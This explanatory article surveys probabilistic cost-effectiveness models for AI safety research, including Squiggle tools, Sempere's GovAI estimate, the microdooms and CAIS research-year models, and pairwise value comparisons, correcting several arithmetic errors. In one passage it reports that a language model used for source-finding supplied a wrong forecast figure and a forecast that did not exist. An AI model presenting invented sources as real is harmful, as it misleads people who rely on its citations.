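# Probabilistic Cost-Effectiveness Models for Valuing AI Safety Research

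## What these models estimate and how they are written

A probabilistic cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good a project does relative to its cost, using ranges with probabilities attached instead of single numbers for uncertain quantities. Charity evaluators have long made cost-effectiveness calculations for health programmes. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has tried to extend them to AI safety research, the technical and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many funders of that research worry chiefly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They rely mostly on judgement and reputation to choose between, for example, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of language models and a fellowship that trains new researchers.

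Much of the push for explicit models came from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019, and from Nuño Sempere, who did much of its evaluation work. Most of QURI's money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Some of the resulting models trace the steps from research to a reduction in risk, and others only compare projects with one another, but both kinds use the same basic arithmetic.

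### A small grant, computed twice

Suppose a funder is considering paying a researcher $36,000 to spend six months writing software for testing AI models. The funder estimates a 60% chance that the researcher will finish. If the software is finished, three research teams will use it and each will save three months of work, for a total of nine months. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, so the expected saving is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 months of research time.

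Only part of that saving is due to the grant, because the researcher might have written the software anyway, unpaid, in the evenings. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected saving without the grant is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 months. The grant's counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, is therefore 3.6 months. Cost-effectiveness is the good a project does divided by what it costs, here 3.6 months for $36,000, or one month of research time for every $10,000.

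Every input so far is a point estimate, a single number with no range, and nobody knows that exactly three teams will turn up. A funder whose honest guess is "somewhere between one and ten" can write that down in Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimates:

```
teams = 1 to 10
monthsSavedPerTeam = 1 to 10
monthsGained = teams * monthsSavedPerTeam * (0.6 - 0.2)
costPerMonth = 36000 / mean(monthsGained)
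```

According to Squiggle's reference documentation, `1 to 10` creates a lognormal distribution with that 90% interval. The estimator sees a 90% chance that the true value is between 1 and 10, a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the value is as likely to be more than double the median as it is to be less than half of it. The median of `1 to 10` is therefore the square root of 1 × 10, about 3.2, rather than the midpoint, 5.5. *Input Types*, a manual page for Guesstimate, an older QURI tool with the same notation, recommends this shape for quantities that must be positive and have a long right tail. Numbers of users often fit this description. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, Guesstimate offers a different curve for proportions that stays between 0 and 1.

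The general-purpose method for multiplying two ranges is random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value for the number of teams and one for the months saved, multiplies them, stores the product and repeats. One draw might be 2 teams and 7 months, which makes 14; the next might be 6 teams and 1.5 months, which makes 9. After thousands of draws, the stored products form a distribution with an average and percentiles.

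For lognormals there is also a shortcut by hand. If the factors are independent, according to *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, one takes the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile for each factor, squares the logarithms of these ratios, adds them up, and takes the square root to get the logarithm of the product's own ratio. Both ratios here are 10, so the product's is 10 to the power √2, or about 26. If the researcher finishes, then, the software saves between 2 and 51 months, with a median of 10. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would have given 1 to 100, which is too wide, because both guesses are unlikely to miss badly in the same direction. (That assumes independence. Good software probably attracts more teams *and* saves each of them more time. If the two numbers rose and fell in lockstep, 1 to 100 would be right after all.)

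The mean of that product is about 16 months, well above its median of 10. A lognormal is skewed. Its values cannot fall below zero but can be very large, and a few very large draws raise the mean without moving the median. A reader's comment on the post *Making better estimates with scarce information* gives the relation as mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the quantity's logarithm. For `1 to 10`, the mean is 4.0 and the median 3.2. For `1 to 1000`, the mean is about 287 and the median 32, and roughly two thirds of that mean comes from the 5% of cases above 1,000, outside the estimator's stated range. The post warns that this mean can lead to extreme results. The commenter replies that this is desirable if the lognormal describes the tail correctly, and otherwise suggests truncating or capping the distribution.

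Replacing the point estimates with ranges raises the grant's expected counterfactual value from 3.6 months of research time to 6.5, and lowers the cost per month from $10,000 to about $5,500. The value rises because the point estimates were near the medians and so left out rare large successes. The 6.5 months is an average over very different outcomes. If we assume that a researcher who would finish unpaid would also finish when paid, then in 40% of cases the software never appears, even with the grant, and in another 20% it appears with or without it. The grant therefore changes nothing in 60% of cases, so its *median* counterfactual value is zero.

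### Why malaria nets are easier

Work of this kind usually follows the example of GiveWell, which evaluates charities in global health and development. Its analysts can start from field trials that counted deaths with and without bed nets. *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* (Sempere, 2022) explains that GiveWell assesses each charity in units that suit it, such as malaria deaths averted, and then converts the result into a common unit, the good done by doubling someone's consumption for a year. GiveWell counted the life of a child under five as 117 such doublings. The work is expensive. GiveWell spent around $8.5 million in 2020 to direct hundreds of millions of dollars.

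The estimate for the imaginary grant stops at months of research time, but the funder cares about lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Someone therefore has to estimate how much a month of this research lowers that probability. No one can observe the effect, because a world that escapes catastrophe looks much the same whether the research prevented the catastrophe or was never needed. Sempere proposes instead asking good forecasters how large the existential risk is before and after a project, and taking the difference. He conceded in 2022 that forecasting systems were too weak to do this reliably.

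A paper on AI safety also helps only if somebody later builds on it or decides differently because of it, whereas a bed net directly protects the child who sleeps under it. Sempere writes that a full unit of research value would have to include further research, mentorship and the authors' prestige, among other things, and each of these raises its own question about what would have happened anyway. Longtermist funders, who give great weight to the effects of their money on the far future, did not know how much good their last dollar did, so they would have had little to compare with even a sound estimate for one project.

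### From evaluations without numbers to five steps

Sempere's series of posts, *Estimating value*, begins with a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors, moves on to small charitable projects and forum posts, and reaches whole organisations in 2021. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) set out to learn how useful "quantified evaluation" would be in this domain. For each organisation, he listed the questions one would have to answer to reach a number, then tried to answer them.

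Sempere got furthest where a model already existed. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a nuclear war or similar disaster, had published a Guesstimate model comparing its own work with AI safety. The model gave about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good at ALLFED than in AI safety. Sempere substituted his own numbers where he disagreed and got roughly 50%. He distrusted the 95% figure but was glad to have the model because it gave him something specific to disagree with. He had less to work with when he evaluated other organizations. He read testimony to the US Congress by staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and found it thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had changed any policy. At the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he sorted the researchers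 by whether their work seemed valuable to him, and commenters called the result "almost unfairly subjective".

He did not produce numbers that could rank the organisations. He wrote that this would still require settling or quantifying the open questions about each one and converting everything to a common unit. He also warned readers not to base real decisions on the evaluations, partly because of his own record. By his count, his earlier review of 24 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same field, contained two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones, and his assessment of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. A model that uses such evaluations as inputs inherits their mistakes, and its intervals cover only the uncertainties the evaluator knew about.

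The five-step plan of 2022 was meant to supply what had been missing. It begins with narrow units, each made for one type of work. For research, the unit might be a project weighted by its quality and relevance. Sempere prefers units that add up, so that two are twice as good as one, because an evaluator can then total an organisation's output and divide it by the budget. Forecasting scores and citation indices do not add up in this way, but they take much less work to produce and still allow a ranking. The next step is to evaluate many projects in these units, with the uncertainty written out, so that other people can check and combine the evaluations.

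Conversion factors then translate the results into more general units. Climate scientists, for example, count a tonne of methane as about thirty tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. An AI safety model would similarly convert quality-weighted research into percentage points of existential risk. Sempere wants the estimate in narrow units to capture uncertainty about how much a project produced, and the conversion factor to capture uncertainty about how good that output is. A reader who accepts the count of papers but thinks papers matter less can then change only the conversion factor.

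The intervals widen with every conversion, but Sempere argues that distributions can span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and still leave one option clearly ahead. If both estimates use the same uncertain conversion factor, that factor cancels out of the comparison. Even for independent estimates, if one project is worth `1 to 1000` units and the other `100 to 100000`, the second is better about 94% of the time. It is unclear how often real projects are this far apart. Sempere guessed that, for any given pair, reasonable confidence about which is better is more likely to fall between 70% and 85% than between 40% and 60%, but he offered this as an intuition from forecasting, without data.

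Some comparisons depend on what Sempere calls crucial considerations, such as how heavily to discount the future or how much an animal's life counts relative to a human's. Better evidence or forecasting may resolve a few of these. For questions of value, he would let users enter their own answers and have the software recompute the result. Finally, he proposes scaling up evaluation through more evaluators, automation, and crowds of forecasters who predict what an evaluation would find, so that experts need to carry out only some of the evaluations. He is aware of the complaint that expected-value calculations can mislead, and requires only that they do better than whatever people would otherwise have used.

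### The tools, and where they stand

Guesstimate, Squiggle's forerunner, works like a spreadsheet whose cells accept ranges. Squiggle keeps the notation but replaces the grid with text, which suits larger models and lets an author define functions, such as one that returns a different distribution for each future year. QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)* says the language's first purpose is to help people write down distributions and functions that they estimate by judgement. Squiggle's *Introduction* says the language is not for data analysis, cannot do Bayesian inference (revising a distribution automatically from new data), and probably has mathematical bugs. A Squiggle model therefore records what its author believes, and evidence affects it only when the author changes a number.

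QURI opened Squiggle to the public in August 2022 and a year later added Squiggle Hub, a website where people share models that others can inspect and alter. These were modest projects; the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* puts QURI's funding up to June 2022 at a little over $850,000, from two funders.

Even skilled specialists struggled with the programming and made errors in their models, so in January 2025 QURI released Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write the code. The user describes what to estimate, and the system drafts a program, fixes it until it runs, checks the results for anything suspicious and adds documentation, usually within three minutes and for less than 40 cents. Gooen found that building a model with it took 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. Early use outside the team was light, with 30 people running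 168 jobs in the months around the launch.

The quality of the drafts is much less clear. At the launch, QURI had no quantitative measure of it, partly because there is no known right answer to score a cost-effectiveness estimate against. QURI informally judged that the drafts were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that repeated runs on the same question could reach very different results. One draft valued the social benefit of smoking to a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. QURI advised users to generate several versions and rework them heavily.

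Those remarks concern Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations behind current models. QURI later moved the tool to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write programs of about 500 lines, up from about 200, and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. It reported meaningful improvements in code generation from initial testing. This is evidence about whether the programs run, but little evidence about whether their numbers are sensible. In a user survey, *Help Shape Squiggle's Future*, QURI also asked how valuable people found the language and why, and promised to publish the main findings if enough of them replied.

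In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced in June that the institute would do no new research and build no new software. It had been mainly one person for the previous year. Gooen cited tight computing budgets and a growing concern that advanced AI might arrive soon. Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, judging that the job had a higher expected value than continuing with QURI. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub remain online and still receive security updates, and outside contributions are still reviewed.

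## Modelling the path from research to reduced risk

The estimate for the imaginary software grant stopped at months of research time. A pathway model goes further by breaking a project's impact into steps, estimating each one, and combining the estimates into a result in an absolute unit, such as percentage points of existential risk. Published examples range from five numbers multiplied together to a program that simulates the sixty-year careers of about 300 guests at a conference party.

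### Five numbers for GovAI

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) mostly compares grants with one another, but it also includes a short estimate of the path from research to reduced risk. The estimate is for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British group that researches how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Sempere gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, AGI being roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If so, he gave a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and in that case a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He put the chance of things going well at 50% without GovAI and 55% with it. These were quick guesses from September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and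 are now useful as a worked example.

The first three numbers multiply to 3.24%, the chance that events take the one route on which the model gives GovAI any influence. On that route GovAI adds five percentage points:

```
0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.00162
```

This recalculation gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.162%, or about 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Sempere printed half that, 0.081%. Also multiplying by the initial 50% gives his figure, but that is a mistake if the rise from 50% to 55% is in percentage points, as he wrote it.

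He then replaced the numbers with Squiggle ranges of 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030, 10% to 50% for Britain, 80% to 100% for DeepMind and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. He reported a result of 0.52%, about six times his first estimate, and said that a shift of around an order of magnitude should surprise nobody. After his code cuts off impossible probabilities, the means of the four ranges are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 points. Because the ranges are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, about 0.052%. The reported figure is ten times too high, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. By the same recalculation, the median is only about 0.011%, and roughly 98% of the model's draws fall below 0.52%.

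With both errors corrected, using ranges lowers the estimate from 16 basis points to 5, whereas in Sempere's version it raised the estimate from 8 to 52. Most of the drop comes from a change in his view of GovAI's effect rather than from using distributions as such. He noted in a code comment that he changed his mind about the effect while writing the range, and the range's mean is about half of his original five points.

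Sempere judged whether this was a good buy by using a price suggested by another forum writer, Linch, of $100 million to $1 billion for each basis point of risk reduction. He applied it to a reduction of 0.72%, which matches neither of his results, and got $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At 5.2 basis points, the range is $520 million to $5.2 billion. GovAI's budget was also far below this lower range, so using it doesn't change his conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity.

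It depends much more on the five points. Sempere based them mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called the method very crude and could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from below 0.5 points to above 5.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who commented on the work, found the result too optimistic. He also trusted it less than most such calculations because it left out field-building, the recruiting and training of people for AI governance, which he considered GovAI's main route to impact. Sempere referred to his earlier reasoning about Dafoe and maintained that a handwavy estimate was still meaningful. His reply addressed the size of the effect but not the omitted route. The model therefore includes no benefit from GovAI training someone who later shapes American policy. Adding a beneficial route can only raise the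 total, so if Lifland is right on both points, the DeepMind route must be worth a good deal less than Sempere thought.

### Sharing out a total among careers

The microdooms model, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, estimates what one more person in AI safety is worth. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 of them make a basis point. The model does not follow anyone's research to a result. It assumes how much risk a field of ideal size could remove, and a logarithmic curve for how the benefit grows with the workforce:

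```
R(n) = D × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + N)
```

Here *n* is the number of people in the field, *N* is the ideal number, set at 100,000, and *D* is the risk reduction achieved at that size, set at 20 percentage points. With a workforce of 350, the next person averts 49 microdooms. The slope of the curve is close to *D* / (*n* ln *N*), so the value of an extra person is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the field. The ideal size matters much less, since raising it tenfold to a million only lowers the value of the next person from 49 microdooms to 41.

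The workforce has since grown. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Using all 1,100 in the formula lowers the value of one more career to 16 microdooms, while using only the technical staff gives 29. Readers thought the count was too low because it covers people at recognised safety organisations and misses others, such as academics who do the same work under another name. If the true total were twice as large, the value would be 8 microdooms. McAleese also estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year, and at that rate the model's answer would halve in under four years.

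The curve gives odd results at its lower end. The first person in the field reduces risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the first 350 together reduce it by about 10, half of what 100,000 people could achieve. No evidence supports these figures, which follow from the choice of a logarithm. The same post includes two other models. In one, risk falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each newcomer averts 10 microdooms. In the other, the existing 350 people have already reduced risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction, so the median person averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. The post's author called the models extremely naive, and all of them assume the total risk reduction, 10 or 20 points, and calculate each person's contribution from it.

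*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) includes several steps that the microdooms model leaves out. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, built a deliberately pessimistic spreadsheet model in which the user can change every input.

| | Microdooms model, 2023 | Career calculator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20 percentage points removable by an ideal field | 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe |
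| Existing field | 350 people | About 1,100 people, 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years |
| Returns to more work | Logarithmic | 5% of the risk removed per doubling of research |
| One person's contribution | A career | 3.6 years before AGI, counted as 1.7 because juniors produce less |
| Share that nobody else would have done | All of it | 30% |
| Result | 49 microdooms | $13.6 million of good, about 0.04 microdooms |

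The calculator measures value in donations to GiveWell's top charities. Hazem assumed that these charities save a life for $4,000 and that a catastrophe would destroy about 90 billion lives, counting future generations at a discount. The $13.6 million would therefore save 3,400 lives, and dividing by 90 billion gives the 0.04 microdooms in the table. (Multiplying the listed inputs directly gives about half as much.) Hazem then reduced the charities' estimated value because a child saved today might have been saved anyway by a benign AGI or might die in a catastrophe soon afterwards. This raises the cost of saving a life to about $5,400, so matching the research career would take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

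The result is about 400 times smaller than the updated microdooms figure, and much of the gap came from an error. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that an AGI timelines forecast Hazem had dated to January 2026 did not exist. Hazem had used a language model to find sources, had probably not checked this one, and could not say where the number came from. Hazem added a warning that the article now only illustrates what sceptical assumptions imply, but otherwise left it unchanged. Using 25% instead multiplies the benefit by 33, from $5.1 million a year to roughly $170 million.

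The 5% per doubling is no better supported, since it comes from a suggestion in a forum comment and Hazem writes that nobody has measured it. Hazem also reports that lowering it to 3% cuts the result to $1 million a year. This may be an error, because a benefit proportional to the percentage would fall only to about $3 million.

Several readers objected that, whatever values these inputs take, the calculator allows safety research to be useless but never harmful. Michael Dickens called this the biggest omission, and believed that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for more than two decades, thought that the effect of a person's work on AI would easily outweigh that of everything else in their life, and that the hard part was making the effect positive. In his view, even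 worthless research does harm because it takes up attention.

Hazem proposed adjusting the model to give a 90% chance that each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This reduces the expected benefit by only a fifth, whereas even odds would reduce it to zero. Dickens answered that a newcomer would do better to work out why earlier research had backfired than to adjust the inputs. The objection also applies to Sempere's GovAI model, whose code cuts every range off at zero. Even without that cut-off, writing a project's effect as the lognormal `0.001 to 0.1` rules out harm, because a lognormal variable is always positive.

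### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, commissioned much more detailed models in 2023 to help it choose between programmes that draw people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), and none of the models estimates effects on existential risk. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity and stays in AI. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other people's time is weighted relative to the scientist's, so a professor's hour counts ten times as much and an engineer's or PhD student's hour a tenth as much.

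Each participant's contribution is an integral over a sixty-year career:

```
QARYs = s × a × ∫ from 0 to 60 of h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt
```

The constants *s* and *a* are the weights for role and ability. The integral contains the share of time spent on research (*h*), the relevance of the topic (*r*), productivity relative to the person's peak (*p*), a discount for later research (*d*) and the probability of still being in the profession (*q*). The model computes this for each participant with and without the programme, adds up the differences, and divides the total by the cost.

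In the simplest case, a $100,000 programme supports 100 scientists who would otherwise work on topics irrelevant to safety. It gives each of them a 1% chance of spending all sixty years on adversarial robustness instead. Every other factor equals one, so the programme produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per scientist. That makes 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per million dollars.

CAIS applied the same method to an evening social on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The event cost $5,200, about $15 a guest.

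| Stage of the model | QARYs from the social | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and attendance | 180 | 34,000 |
| Weights for professors, engineers and students | 400 | 77,000 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 150 | 29,000 |

The first row is about 300 guests at 0.6 QARYs each. Many of the guests were professors, so the weights turn them into about 680 scientist-equivalents. At the third stage the model drops the 1% chance from the simple case and assumes that the evening raised the average relevance of a guest's research from 0.206 to 0.257, for good. Multiplying 680 people by sixty years and by that difference of 0.051 gives the 2,100. (Ability plays no part here, since the model sets it to one for every guest.)

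The last stage removes more than nine tenths of the benefit, nearly all of it by discounting later research. CAIS values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, and at that rate sixty years of work are worth about as much as four and a half years of work at today's value. The argument for 20% is that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so an early paper can draw in many later researchers. CAIS also considered 30% plausible, and acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study and so will come later.

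The discount hardly affects the ranking of events for professionals, because it cuts the estimates for the social, a workshop and a prize competition each by a factor of about 14. It matters more for younger people. In the companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the final stage cut the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, by a factor of about 70, to 43 QARYs for $9 million. AI systems now do a growing share of research, which makes a unit based on human hours over sixty-year careers less useful. A person who directs many such systems may achieve far more in an hour than these weights allow, and the later decades of the career may contain little human research.

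The model estimates that the social produces quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) at a cost of $35 each. CAIS compared this with paying a very able scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. That comes to 84 QARYs, or about $6,000 each. The total is this high because the model treats the scientist as ten times as able as average and the topic as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, then applies a slight discount. A reader who looked for the tenfold ability assumption in the code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the assumption was stored. CAIS did not conclude that it should run only socials, because they are hard to scale up and it wanted the models to support its decisions without determining them.

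CAIS set the relevance weights by its own judgement, and they can change almost any result. A prize competition on trojans, weighted at 10, yields 26 QARYs, while a similar but slightly cheaper one on a topic weighted at 100 yields 490. According to CAIS, two plausible views about which topics matter could produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Unlike the discount, relevance does not cancel out when events are compared, because different events steer people towards different topics.

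For the social, one reader traced the gain in relevance to a line of code that adds 0.2 × 3 to (2/10) × 100. The program then divides the total, 20.6, by 400 guests. The reader took this to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2, and wondered where that came from. The reader also noticed that the model's expected attendance is only about 310, so one of the two attendance figures is probably wrong. Dividing by 310 would raise the benefit by nearly a third.

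CAIS said it had asked people with experience of such events what participants worked on before and after, and had combined their answers with its own weights for the topics. It admitted that most of its assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". Another reader replied that this might help CAIS turn its intuitions into decisions, but was of little use to anyone who did not know what those intuitions were based on. Given CAIS's account of its method, the line of code may well describe a one-in-five chance that a single guest moves to a topic weighted at 100, rather than 103 people changing course. If the chance were one in ten, the social would produce about 77 QARYs instead of 150.

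## Valuing one research project relative to another

A pathway model requires an estimate of something nobody has observed, such as how many basis points of risk a research group removes. A funder choosing between two proposals may need only their value ratio, meaning how many times as valuable one is as the other. In QURI's work on value ratios, Sempere asked people to estimate them in 2022, and Gooen proposed them in 2023 as a format for storing estimates produced by any method. Sempere distinguished these uses and thought the format might remain promising even if quick questioning did not.

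### Fifteen documents, six researchers

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six effective altruism researchers, including Gooen, to value 15 documents, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's paper that founded information theory. Each researcher spent an hour or two using an app that showed two documents at a time, and entered the value of one as a multiple of the other, such as 10 or 0.01.

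The app chose the pairs by merge sort, which builds short ordered lists and merges them by comparing their first items. This takes far fewer comparisons than the 105 possible pairs (Gavin Leech, one of the six, answered 36), and it prevents a user from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. One paper served as the reference, with a value of 1. To value another document, Sempere multiplied the answers along each chain of comparisons that linked it to the reference and moved only up or only down in value, then took the geometric mean of the results. If three chains give 60, 20 and 25, the document is worth about 31 reference papers, the cube root of the product of those numbers.

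Merge sort keeps the order consistent, but the estimated ratios can still conflict. Misha Yagudin rated document M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. This implies that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when the app showed M and J together, Yagudin rated M only 33 times as valuable. Leech deliberately tried to be consistent, but one of his ratios was 10 based on one set of comparisons and 50,000 based on another.

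The six participants mostly agreed on the order of the documents but not on how far apart they were. Between the least and most valuable documents, Fin Moorhouse's estimates spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Leech's 12.6. Leech argued in the comments that a stub on the forum's wiki had 100,000 times fewer readers than Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, dealt with an issue 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, which already makes eleven orders of magnitude. Another participant, Linch Zhang, doubted that he had much intuition about the values. He thought most of the value of research depends on whether it caused a few specific things, such as a funder making a better decision, and he would have to think hard about each paper to know. Some participants were also unsure whether "value" meant counterfactual value or something else.

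Sempere had hoped to turn the pooled answers into a standard unit of research value that forecasters could predict, but after seeing the answers he decided to improve the questioning first.

### Fitting one scale to conflicting answers

A geometric mean over chains gives three guesses multiplied together the same weight as one direct answer. The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, replaced it with a regression:

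```
log(stated ratio of i to j) = b_i − b_j + noise
```

Here *b* is the logarithm of an item's value, set to zero for the reference paper, and the noise is the person's error on that question. Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, ordinary least squares can find the values of *b* that minimise the sum of squared errors across all the answers.

Applied to Yagudin's four answers alone, the regression gives M about 62 times the value of J. The chain implies a ratio of 400 and the direct answer is 33, so they differ by a factor of 12. The regression spreads this difference evenly, changing each of the four answers by a factor of about 1.9. Its result is closer to 33 than the geometric mean of the two ratios, 115, because the chain combines the errors of three answers and the direct answer has only one.

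The method works for any set of questions that connects all the items, directly or through others, so it doesn't require merge sort. Moss also advised people *not* to aim for consistency, since someone who derives each answer from earlier ones adds no new information. Henry Scheffé published a version of the approach in 1952, and *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) identifies which patterns of comparisons guarantee that the estimates converge on the true values as answers accumulate. This guarantee covers only random error, so more answers will not reveal a shared bias that leads everyone to overrate the same paper.

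Moss ran the regression on the six researchers' data. For five of them, the typical error on a question was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech it was a factor of nine, but it was similar to the others' once Moss removed four outlying answers. Moss also measured agreement among the six and was impressed by the result, 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The choice of documents probably accounts for much of that. Almost anyone would rank Shannon above a forum comment, but funders usually have to choose between proposals that are much more alike. Deep Funding, a project that divides grants among the software components behind the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks jurors to compare two components at a time, so two jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. According to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), two jurors picked the same winner 89% of the time when the components varied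 widely in importance, but only 63% of the time when all of them were core components.

Even the pooled estimates were imprecise. Moss's 95% interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference paper. He did not trust the interval's width, partly because the paper's value depends on how soon somebody else would have invented information theory, and the researchers may not all have considered this.

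### Nine grants, valued twice

In Sempere's second experiment, which also produced the GovAI estimate, six people valued the nine large grants that Open Philanthropy, a major American funder, had made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. Four of the six had taken part in the first experiment. They estimated each grant's counterfactual value in hindsight, so a grant to a good project could be worth very little if another funder would have paid for it.

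Participants first used the app, which now accepted ranges such as `1 to 10`. They then filled in a tree, comparing grants of each kind with a reference grant of that kind, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. (One participant put that year at 0.03% of existential risk.) Five people completed both methods, each giving two 90% intervals for every grant. In 19 of the resulting 45 pairs, the intervals did not overlap. One person had six non-overlapping pairs out of nine, and another had one.

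Calibration can be partly checked without knowing what any grant was really worth, because two intervals for the same grant that do not overlap cannot both contain its true value. At least 19 of the 90 intervals must therefore have missed, whereas good 90% intervals should miss about nine times. The real number of misses may be higher, because overlapping intervals can both be wrong. Some of the misses may be due to how Sempere converted the app's answers into intervals. He also suspected that some people had given a range for a grant's *expected* value, which would be narrower than the range for its actual value.

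Sempere also had not planned for negative values, which arose because some participants thought certain grants might have done harm. He combined the estimates with a geometric mean, which does not work for a mixture of positive and negative numbers, so the results were badly wrong where the signs differed. A reader later found that the combined range for one fellowship programme reached down to −73, although no participant's estimate went below −2.4.

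About a month after the first estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among the grants. The new intervals mostly overlapped. For the grant to GovAI, then part of Oxford University, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from −16 to 54, while the other four lay between 20 and 233. The widest range covers four orders of magnitude, so it easily overlaps with the others, but the others are not far apart either.

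Sempere took this convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. People may have learned relevant facts from one another, or they may have deferred to whoever sounded most confident. They had also all read the same briefing, which contained some of Sempere's opinions. This did not worry him much, because he thought anchoring on an accurate view does no harm. Lifland, the forecaster who had criticised the GovAI estimate, replied that Sempere would naturally think so because the opinions were his. A second group working independently could have helped separate these explanations, but Sempere did not run one.

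The exercise took between 2.6 and 4.9 person-hours per grant. Sempere guessed that effective altruism funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so one or two full-time staff could value them all. But he recommended the method only for fairly minor decisions and preferred a pathway model for major ones. Pathway models also rest on personal judgement, but a critic can dispute their individual estimates, such as a 30% chance, which isn't possible with a single judgement like "three times as valuable".

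### Storing ratios as a program

In 2023, Gooen proposed the relative value function, a program that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. He wanted to avoid losing information, as happens when an estimator converts everything to one unit and records only a range for each item.

Suppose that giving a dollar to an average person is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life. The range is wide because incomes differ and the conversion from money to health is guesswork. Five dollars are then worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Treating these ranges as independent implies that $5 is between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as valuable as $1, with a 37% chance that $1 is worth more. Accounting for the correlation gives a ratio of 5, because the value of a dollar, though unknown, is the same on both sides of the comparison.

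Research projects often share an unknown in the same way. Imagine two papers that belong to one research agenda, whose importance might be anything from 0.01 to 100 on some arbitrary scale. Paper A contributes `2 to 8` units of progress to the agenda and paper B `1 to 4`:

```
agenda = SampleSet.fromDist(0.01 to 100)
papers = {
  a: agenda * (2 to 8),
  b: agenda * (1 to 4)
}
valueRatio(x, y) = papers[x] / papers[y]
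```

`SampleSet.fromDist` makes Squiggle draw a list of values for the agenda once and reuse it. Both papers therefore share the same agenda value in every draw, and it cancels when the program divides one paper's value by the other's. The resulting ratio, `valueRatio("a", "b")`, has a median of 2 and a 90% interval of about 0.75 to 5.3, and there is an 88% probability that paper A is more valuable. If a funder had stored only a separate range for each paper, the interval would run from 0.003 to 1,450 and the probability would be 57%.

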